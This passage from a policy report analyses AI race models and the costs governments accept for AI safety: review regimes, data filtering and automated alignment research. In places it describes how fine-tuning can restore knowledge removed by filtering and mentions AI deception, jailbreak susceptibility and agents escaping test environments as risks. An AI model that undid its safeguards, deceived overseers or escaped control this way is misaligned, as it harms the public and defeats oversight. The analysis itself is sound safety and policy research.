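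*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, pausing lowers a state's capability and so makes it less likely to win, but a state that pauses and still wins causes no disaster. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing one, a figure based on surveys of experts.

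The table uses the paper's formulas to show how bad a disaster must be before each state prefers to pause. It gives the harm as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The figures are for a race in which the winner takes everything and a lead strongly affects who wins.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Leader pauses if the follower does | Leader pauses even if the follower races | Follower pauses if the leader does | Follower pauses even if the leader races |
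|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 88% | Always | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A longer lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. If both states think a disaster would be twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader in the bottom row pauses whatever the follower does. The follower races because the pause gives it a chance to win. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

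If two evenly matched states both put the cost at five times the value of a safe win, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and race if it did not. With the longer lead in the bottom row, the leader pauses whether or not it trusts the follower to, and the follower then prefers to pause as well.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas it determines how much a given lead improves the chance of winning. Doubling σ lowers the cost at which evenly matched states pause from 1.6 to 0.8 if the rival pauses, and from 8.9 to 2.2 if it races. If σ is read as it works in the formulas, this result agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding about decisive races.

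The model is of limited use for studying ordinary safety costs because it allows only an all-or-nothing choice. A government would more often consider a monitor that uses 20 per cent more compute, or a six-week delay, than a complete halt. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding an option to continue more carefully, but expect it to be rational only under very specific conditions.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes less reckless followers. It finds that a follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the follower is not very capable. It contrasts this with races between highly adversarial states. Followers may therefore differ from one another as much as they differ from leaders.

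### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this on people they recruited online. Each player represented a company and competed against one other player. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round onwards, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

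The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and their general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

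The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis, and the evidence for it is weak. After both players chose Safe in a round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and it rose to 0.113 when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. In a simpler analysis that did not let the effect of position vary with the previous moves, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Choosing Unsafe also put players ahead, so it is hard to tell which caused which.

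The experiment gives more support to the idea that players copy a rival's recklessness than to the idea that falling behind makes them reckless. If a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002). In the preregistered type of analysis, the estimate was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance.

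Online players with a few pounds at stake are a poor guide to how governments would behave. The setback in the game also hurt only the winner, so a trailing player had nothing to fear from a reckless opponent's accident. If a disaster would harm both sides, the trailing side would have more reason to want the leader to be careful.

### What a single variable hides

Each of these models represents most or all of the cost of safety with one quantity. Armstrong and colleagues subtract that quantity from a team's score, Roussel and colleagues from the team's chance of winning, and Fudenberg and Koh from the team's speed. This works reasonably well for compute, delay and lost capability, which all weaken the side that accepts the safety measure. Disclosure is different because it strengthens the rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it would reduce the gap, Δ, rather than the leader's score.

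The models also tend to charge both sides the same price for safety. A small extension of the full-information model shows why that matters. Suppose each unit of safety takes q from the leader's score and p from the follower's. The earlier reasoning then gives:

leader's safety = Δ / (q − p × (1 − e)), up to a maximum of 1

If both prices are 1, this is Δ/e again. The next table applies it to the earlier case, in which enmity is 0.8.

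| Situation | Leader's price | Follower's price | Gap | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Only the leader has a cheaper safety technique | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Both have the technique | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Only the leader has it, but using it reveals enough to halve the gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 33% |

A technique that halves the cost of safety could raise the leader's safety from 25 to 67 per cent. If using it also reveals enough to halve the gap, the leader's safety rises only to 33 per cent, and most of the benefit is lost. A model with a single cost variable would show only the fall in cost.

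Sharing the technique brings a smaller gain than keeping it private, because the follower can then overtake at less risk. Sharing still doubles the leader's safety compared with the original case. This assumes the leader always wins. If the follower might win anyway, the leader has a stronger reason to share.

The costs also affect the two sides differently. Compute matters more to the side with fewer chips, currently China. A leader can accept some delay while its lead is long, but in a race to reach a threshold, every week of delay makes a follower less likely to catch up. Disclosure matters more to the leader because its methods are the ones worth copying.

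A follower may still want to hide how far behind it is, and that can make the race more dangerous for both. In the original case, a leader that knows its gap is 0.2 chooses a safety level of 25 per cent. If the follower exaggerates its progress and the leader believes the gap is only 0.1, the leader cuts its safety level to 12.5 per cent.

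## Which safety costs have governments accepted or refused?

Models of a race require assumptions about how much each safety cost matters to a state. What governments order, buy and refuse gives some evidence, although they seldom explain which cost was decisive. In 2026 the United States and China both accepted some delay before AI models reached the public, but neither announced any agreement to let the other inspect its laboratories.

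### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for defence contractors, describes the strategy as one of three coordinated memoranda from that day.

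| Clause | Kind of cost | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Latest models in use within 30 days of public release | Calendar | Refuses a long wait after release |
| Removal of "blockers", with testing and certification on the list | Calendar | Refuses delay unless a law requires it |
| "Any lawful use" terms in contracts | Capability | Refuses limits set by the supplier |
| Substantial spending on data centres and other computing power | Compute | Accepts the expense, though for using AI |
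| Wider access to the department's data | Disclosure | Accepts it inside the department |

The 30-day limit is a main criterion for choosing which models to buy. The 30 days start when a model goes on public sale, so the department has to install, secure and test it within a month. Early access from the supplier would leave more time for tests.

Hegseth probably saw testing as an obstacle. He wanted to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, security approvals, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. This could mean that he wanted tests to run more smoothly, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing among those policies. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, so the tests that Congress requires remain.

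Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to add an "any lawful use" clause to every contract for AI services. Under the clause, a supplier can no longer forbid a use that the law allows, but the department can still restrict its own staff.

Hegseth wanted more computing power for running AI, from data centres to the battlefield, and expected to benefit from the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing. This suggests that the department could afford a monitor that uses 20 per cent more compute, but it does not show that the department would choose to buy one.

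On disclosure, Hegseth wanted information to move more freely within the department. If its AI office requests data, officials who refuse must justify the refusal within seven days, and three million staff are to have leading AI models at all classification levels. Wider access means more people could leak, so he accepted some risk to secrecy for the sake of capability. He did not mention outside evaluators.

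### Is slowness riskier than imperfect alignment?

In the memorandum's best-known sentence, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment or estimate either risk.

Even if he is right, the department should not necessarily skip tests. He compared two total risks, but whether a test is worthwhile depends on how much it changes each of them. Suppose the expected harm is 10 units from moving too slowly and 4 from misaligned systems. A two-week test that halves the harm from misalignment and adds half a unit of harm from delay is still worthwhile, because it avoids 2 units of harm and causes only 0.5.

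The memorandum also covers only the department's adoption of models, not their training. The department buys its frontier models from companies, which decide when to train them and how much to spend on alignment. Waiting to adopt a model already on sale puts soldiers behind any enemy who has it, while a delay to training means the whole country keeps using its existing models for longer. A military that refuses to wait more than 30 days for a model anyone can buy might therefore still accept a six-week delay to a training run, especially if its rival would not have a comparable model for months.

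The US Navy has repeated Hegseth's trade-off. In July 2026 it released a strategy to "weaponize" data and AI, signed by Hung Cao, the acting Secretary of the Navy, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Navy CTO* quotes the strategy's claim that a "wartime footing" ensures that the risks of moving slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. The wording is odd, since a wartime footing does not change how dangerous a misaligned system is. The Navy's main measure of success is the time it takes to turn operational data into an effect on the battlefield.

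The U.S. Navy also plans to "push risk determinations to the lowest level". This saves calendar time because a unit does not have to wait for headquarters. However, a junior officer may not know about a fault that another unit has found, or be able to judge a danger that extends beyond one ship.

Use of AI has grown quickly under this policy. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* (2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI, had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025. Much of that use is office work, so the numbers are weak evidence of how carefully the armed forces test AI for combat.

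### Losing a supplier over usage limits

In February, a month after the memorandum, the department had to choose between two of its aims. Hegseth told Anthropic to remove its guardrails on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that might compel the company to hand over its technology.

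After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it had previously given only to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge called the label "Orwellian".

If the department had cared only about capability, it would have kept the model, because a model that refuses two kinds of task is more useful than no model. It seems to have cared more about who sets the limits. It lost little by dropping the model, since OpenAI and Google also sell frontier models, but a state with a single supplier might have accepted the limits. Punishing one company may also have made the others more willing to accept the new terms.

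### American steps that accept delay or disclosure

The Trump administration began by rejecting most safety rules. It revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025. By May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, officials were discussing a government review of new models before release. Some wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block their sale, which would reduce the companies' secrecy without delaying them.

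In June the government went further and temporarily blocked access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds, according to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, which relays a CNBC report. The government restored access after talks with the company. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new models to "trusted partners" at the authorities' request.

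In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described a shift of power from the companies to the government. A White House official told CNBC that the tests were voluntary and that companies still decided when to release their models. The block in June makes the official's account hard to accept in full, because a company that has lost access to its market once has a strong reason to agree to tests.

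In August, the White House finalised its plan to review AI models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the review would be voluntary and exempt cheaper open models. Nobody can recall an open model's weights once they are released, so a safety review would seem more urgent for these models. But open models have usually been weaker than the best closed ones, and a review could slow American developers that compete with cheap Chinese models.

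According to Axios' sources, as reported in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), the government would examine new models in secure environments, and the developer's employees could make only limited use of them for 30 days. The Blaze is a partisan outlet repeating anonymous sources, so the details are uncertain. If they are right, the government accepts delaying internal use as well as release. A full 30-day ban on using a model that would have made the developer's research 1.1 times as fast would delay the next model by about three days. If the model would have doubled the speed, the delay would be 15 days.

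CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the government had still not published the rules of the review. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) adds that a coalition of left and right wanted the rules made public, and that the government had left most open-source developers out of its preview. Keeping the rules secret may stop a rival from learning which dangerous skills the government looks for, but it also stops outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good.

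Six companies accepted outside auditors in September, when they signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering binding rules. The companies had not yet carried out much of this by December. On the 3rd, officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

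- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By the same day, it is to announce how it will watch for models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal controls in place and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

An auditor hired three months after the accord was signed has not yet delayed any model. The government also gives up almost nothing under the accord, because the companies pay the auditors and reveal their secrets to them. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) notes that Trump himself does not share the fear of losing control of AI and thinks nobody can hold back its development.

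### Talks with China

The United States has been more cautious about disclosure to China. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected the next exchange by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's State Council used nearly the same wording but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Exchanging views and reporting accidents require much less disclosure than the inspections used under arms control treaties.

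In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the US and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods would disclose more than exchanging views would. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

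Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this promise, and Trump used his visit to reject "any form of globalist regulation". An unwritten promise without inspections has no disclosure cost, but neither side can check whether the other keeps it.

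### China's review before public release

China has required a review for longer than the United States and applies it to far more services. In July 2023 it issued binding rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (Bit Wise, 2024) describes how officials apply the rules, based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers.

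A company with a public chatbot usually starts by registering its algorithm, which is simple. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, then asks for a much fuller filing. The company submits its own safety assessment, its test questions and a list of blocked keywords, and creates accounts for officials to test the model before launch. If they object to the model's answers, the company retrains it and tries again. One lawyer said it was not really possible to fail, but some companies can be stuck in this cycle for a long time.

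Estimates of how long the review takes come from weak sources. Tech Jacks Solutions gives three to six months and the Longterm Wiki gives two to four, while Bit Wise found that procedures kept changing. Still, the regulator lets many services through. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024, 238 of them registered that year.

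Delaying every new model by several months would heavily burden a country that is about seven months behind. But Chinese developers tend to release models quickly, which suggests that the full review does not delay every version. One possible explanation is that the national standard for these services calls for companies to repeat their own internal assessment after an important update, which a company can do much faster than a government office.

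That standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks in the material that a model learns from or produces:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Calls to overthrow the state, separatism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or health |
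| Commercial violations | 5 | Copied work, revealed trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy |
| Unfitness for sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless medical answers |

The company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. A model could therefore pass with 100 forbidden or harmful answers in a sample of 1,000. That threshold may be good enough to keep most political criticism off a chatbot, but it would be a poor rule for dangers where a single failure could be catastrophic, such as an agent escaping its test environment.

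The standard's 31 risks do not include an AI system escaping human control. An earlier technical document behind the standard, ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, but this was a general provision, not a test with a pass mark.

The standard is also meant to limit the capability cost. Models must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or meant to produce illegal content, and must answer all others. Companies need at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The second set covers China's political system, culture and history, so that a model can't pass by avoiding every sensitive subject.

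Each government is reviewing models for the danger it fears most. American officials look for threats to national security, especially hacking, and Chinese officials look mainly for content that could weaken the Communist Party's control. The Chinese standard covers only services offered to the public, so a company can train and use a model internally without this review. China has therefore accepted a delay at public release, the stage where delay does least harm to its position in the race.

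### How Chinese officials describe speed and safety

Chinese officials also want to avoid slowing their companies more than necessary. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised "inclusive and prudent yet agile governance" and lower compliance costs. CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, questioned how far officials could enforce its stricter measures because competition among Chinese AI companies is so fierce.

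Beijing has become stricter about what AI technology leaves the country. In July 2026, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

A draft followed in October. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of some large models. The commerce ministry said it was needed to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control". But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that in recent years the same list has mostly given China leverage over countries that depend on its products, so safety is probably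 not the only motive.

The draft still allows most sales. Companies can let foreigners use restricted models over the internet, and open-source technology is treated more leniently. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), which cites an account linked to Chinese state television. Beijing seems willing to make its companies disclose more to officials, but not to make them give up foreign customers.

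There is less evidence about the Chinese military. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its enemies. That aim resembles Hegseth's position, but the evidence for it is an outsider's judgement rather than an order from a Chinese minister.

### American weapons programmes in the 1950s

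Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer (1962), in *The Weapons Acquisition Process*, studied how the United States developed weapons during the early Cold War. In 12 programmes, development cost on average 3.2 times the original estimate and took 1.36 times as long as planned. The finished weapons usually came close to or exceeded their performance targets.

Governments therefore compromised most on money, much less on time and least on performance. Peck and Scherer also explained why faster development costs more. Engineers who start a step before the previous one is finished have to redo some of the work. A project may have to pursue several designs at once because nobody knows which will succeed, and each additional engineer contributes less than the one before.

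Hegseth's memorandum has a similar order of priorities. He is ready to spend heavily on computing power, but resists delay and limits on what a model may do. If the pattern holds, defence ministries will least resist safety measures that need only more chips.

The comparison has limits. Overruns show which goals a program missed, but officials may have preferred to sacrifice others. Contractors had reason to bid low to win the work, so some of the extra cost was built into the original bids. Peck and Scherer's three measures also leave out disclosure. A bomber that fails a test usually harms only its crew, while a misaligned AI agent could copy itself or attack computers far from the battlefield, so a modern government might have more reason to wait.

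### How far stated policy reveals true priorities

Hegseth may have exaggerated to speed up commanders and officials whom he considered too slow, and a balanced memorandum might have changed nothing. MeriTalk (2026) reported from a conference in San Diego that Navy and Marine Corps leaders, who have to carry out his order, were still struggling to balance speed against safety and security.

We also can't infer the size of a cost from a government's refusal, because the government weighs the cost against the benefit. Suppose that, in the same units, a 30-day review has a cost of 3 and a safety benefit of 5, while an inspection has a cost of 2 and a benefit of 1. The state will accept the review and refuse the inspection, even though the inspection has the lower cost. To learn whether a government minds disclosure more than delay, we would have to see it choose between a measure that requires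 disclosure and one that requires delay, where both would make its AI about equally safe.

The American review and accord mostly burden companies rather than the government, which can accept months of lost sales more easily than a weaker army. Delaying a release may even lengthen the country's lead. The American review is therefore poor evidence that the government would accept slower training.

We learn more from decisions that hurt the government itself, but these can have other motives. The order to stop using Anthropic's models deprived federal agencies of a capable tool, which suggests how strongly the administration objected to a supplier's limits. But the order came during a long political quarrel. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation. The June block on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could likewise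 reflect fear of hacking, distrust of Anthropic, or both.

China's release review is better evidence that a state in a race will accept delay, because Beijing has kept a binding rule for more than three years while Chinese companies trailed American ones. It has done so mainly to control what its citizens read. It is harder to tell whether Beijing would accept the same delay to prevent a loss of control over AI, since that would mean reviewing models before companies or the army use them internally.

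## Why can a safety technique be cheap on one measure and prohibitive on another?

The Pentagon's AI strategy gives officials 30 days to put a newly released model into use, and saving computing power does not earn them extra days. This rule limits only calendar time. A government could instead convert all of a safety technique's costs into months of lost lead and reject the technique only if the total is too high. The two rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same technique.

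### Adding the costs or limiting each one

In this invented example, a state is choosing among three techniques that would make its next model equally safe. Technique A is a monitor that uses a lot of compute. Technique B is a long observation period before anyone may use the model, and technique C is a short test with foreign inspectors present. The state will accept up to 30 per cent extra compute and two weeks' delay, but no foreign access.

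| Technique | Extra compute | Delay | Foreign access | Total loss of lead | Within every limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | None | None | 32 days | Yes |
| B | 0.5% | Eight weeks | None | 57 days | No |
| C | 1% | One week | Inspectors | 17 days | No |

The totals use the Institute for Progress's conversion of compute into time and count every day of delay as a day of lost lead. They also include an expected loss of about nine days from leaks, based on an assumed 10 per cent chance that the inspectors leak a method worth three months.

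Only A is within all three limits, though it needs 50 times as much extra compute as B and 25 times as much as C. A state that instead limited the total loss of lead to 40 days would allow both A and C, and would prefer C. Separate limits can also allow a technique that causes a large total loss. One that used 30 per cent more compute and took two weeks would pass, although it would reduce the lead by about 51 days, three times as much as C.

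Adding the costs relies on uncertain conversions, though it seems more rational than setting a separate limit for each. In the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week delay to pretraining takes away only two or three days of lead. At that ratio, B would take away about four days in total and become the best choice instead of the worst. Separate limits only partly avoid the conversion, because whoever sets a limit of two weeks rather than eight has already judged what a week is worth.

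The case for a separate limit is strongest for disclosure, because the loss is permanent and an expected loss of nine days can include a chance of losing three months. A limit on delay makes sense in a race to a threshold, where the outcome depends on whether the delay is longer than the lead. Compute has no similar cutoff, so it is easier to trade against other things. Bureaucracy probably matters too, because an intelligence agency can veto a visit by foreign inspectors but gains nothing from the chips that the visit would save.

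Limits work badly for measures that increase the lead. Holding back a release can leave followers with less to learn from, and ChinaTalk notes that a government could pair such a delay with restrictions on compute. The lead gained from one measure would then help make up for any lead lost to the other. A state that refused every delay of more than two weeks, whether to training or to release, would forgo these gains.

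### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the pretraining data. This filtering needs little compute if the developer decides on it before training starts, but applying it to a model that has finished pretraining requires a new training run.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of the method. It examined whether removing text about dangerous biology would leave a model without that knowledge, and how hard it would be for an attacker to restore it. It used harmless questions on related subjects to avoid handling real weapons information.

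The filter had two stages. The first searched every training document for terms on a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on sensitive biology. About 92 per cent of the documents passed this search and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier screened the rest and selected which to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

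The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. When the models had to rate four possible answers separately, the unfiltered model got 36 per cent of the sensitive questions right and the most strictly filtered one got 24 per cent, about the same as guessing. On an ordinary multiple-choice test, the same two models scored 43 and 35 per cent, so the filtered model still had some knowledge or some skill at guessing. Filtering had no clear effect on general ability. The strictest filter lowered the average of four general tests from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent, while a gentler version raised it to 57.9.

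Someone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on material they choose. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of sensitive biology papers. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

That is a large improvement, but it would not stop a rival state. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to fine-tune a model a little could do much more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the data and tests they used cost another team over $200,000 to make. A government could pay for something similar, though a small group might struggle to.

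#### What filtering costs before training

Building and running the full two-stage filter took 0.83 per cent of the compute used to train one model. About 70 per cent of this went on building the filter, mostly on having a language model write training examples for the classifier. A developer could reuse the filter for later models, which would reduce the compute it adds per model.

The share is much larger when measured in chip-hours. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18 per cent of the 15,632 chip-hours needed to train one model. The two shares probably differ partly because the keyword search runs on ordinary processors and leaves the AI chips idle. The share would be much smaller for a frontier developer, because the amount of filtering work depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. For a model that needed 100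 times as much training compute per token, the same filtering would take about 0.2 per cent as many chip-hours as training.

Filtering also need not delay training, because the developer can do it while its chips are still training the previous model. If the developer starts late, this filter would delay training by a day and a half, though a frontier developer has more text to process.

Removing a subject from the training data mainly reduces a model's capability in that subject and its neighbours. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered to remove medicine, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical skill, removing individual words and phrases did less harm to biology, a neighbouring subject, than removing whole documents.

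Their largest model was so poor at predicting medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for frontier developers, though frontier models are far larger than those tested.

A developer can restore some of the removed knowledge for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use sensitive information when it appeared in the prompt. This is a weakness if anyone can supply the documents. But a company that keeps its model on its own servers could connect the model to a database that only approved users can access. A ministry would then keep much of the capability, provided that documents in the prompt are a good enough substitute for training on the subject.

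#### The wait for a finished model

Suppose a developer finishes pretraining and then discovers that its model can give too much help with making viruses more infectious. Rathi and Radford conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Refusal training and classifiers are little use against someone who steals the weights. To get the protection of filtered data, the developer has to pretrain another model.

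Developers seldom publish their training schedules, so the length of this wait is hard to estimate. If the next run starts in a month, lasts three months and needs two more months of post-training and tests, the filtered model will be ready in six months. That wait would use up most of a seven-to-nine-month lead if the state refused to use the existing model in the meantime, even though the filter would need little compute.

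Newer results raise doubts about how strong the protection is. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as a stand-in, and counted how much fine-tuning it took to make a filtered model as good at predicting medical papers as an unfiltered one. They compared four methods in models with about 1 billion parameters:

| Method | Tokens of fine-tuning needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million |
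| Removing documents, then "unlearning" after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Removing individual words | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents and suppressing the subject during pretraining | 2.09 million |

These numbers are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style, without learning the specific facts an exam would test. The models in *DETER* are also much smaller. Still, the results suggest that how long a filter lasts depends heavily on what the attacker wants to recover.

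Suppression means training the model to become worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Glarou and Jaggi did this once every 50 training steps, which adds about 2 per cent to the number of steps. The extra protection therefore takes little compute, but it too has to be added during pretraining. The unlearning method is the only one in the table that a developer could apply to a finished model, and it added very little protection.

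Filtering also works only on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite other studies in which removing toxic text from training data did not reliably stop models from producing it. They suspect that a model can learn a general tendency, unlike a precise fact, without seeing specific documents. If so, filtering is a poor defence against misaligned aims, which an AI system could pick up from many parts of its training.

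### The techniques compared

Filtering appears twice in the next table because its costs depend on when the developer decides to use it. Several entries each come from a single experiment or company.

| Technique | Compute | Calendar time | Capability | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters against misuse | About 1% of running compute | None once in place | Some refusals of legitimate requests | None |
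| OpenAI's monitoring of agents | About 20% of the work covered | Part of a two-week pause | Little | None if done in-house |
| Training a model to refuse | Ten minutes on eight chips in one experiment | Almost none | From almost nothing to half of the reasoning score | None |
| Filtering data before pretraining | Under 1% of training | None if done in advance | The removed subject and some of its neighbours | Little |
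| Filtering data for a finished model | A new pretraining run | Months | As above | Little |
| Keeping a model's reasoning readable | Almost none | None | Unknown, possibly large | None |
| 14-day wait before research use | None | A few days | None | None |
| Six weeks of outside testing | Small | None to six weeks | None directly | Depends on access |
| Embedded evaluators | Almost none | Little or none | None | Access close to an employee's |
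| Repeating random parts of a training run | 0.3–30% | 2–180 days | None | A yes-or-no answer |

The compute column is a poor predictor of the other columns. Refusal training and embedded evaluators need very little compute but can have some of the highest entries in those columns.

A state that refused all disclosure could still use most of these techniques, because its companies can run them in private. But its rival would have no evidence that anyone was using them.

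### Exchanging one cost for another

A developer can sometimes bring a technique within a limit on one measure by accepting a greater burden on another. Using more compute is usually the most useful way to do this, which favours the side with more chips.

#### Compute for time

AI agents can do some safety research faster than people. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks.

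Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the result with the others. A separate program scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed on several safety tests, and rejected methods that clearly harmed general ability. For all ten problems, the best method also improved the result on a safety test that the agents had never seen.

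For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150, so luck probably raised it.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than one researcher for eight hours, though this excludes the cost of the chips that trained and tested the small models.

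Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to real product development, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some alignment training but not most of it. The improved version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. The audit covers a small part of what alignment training is for, so this result does not show that 60 hours of such work could replace the whole process.

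Even a complete replacement might save less time than it seems. In the invented ten-week schedule used earlier to explain the critical path, cutting alignment training from four weeks to 60 hours would save only one week, because the tests still couldn't start until the misuse filter was ready.

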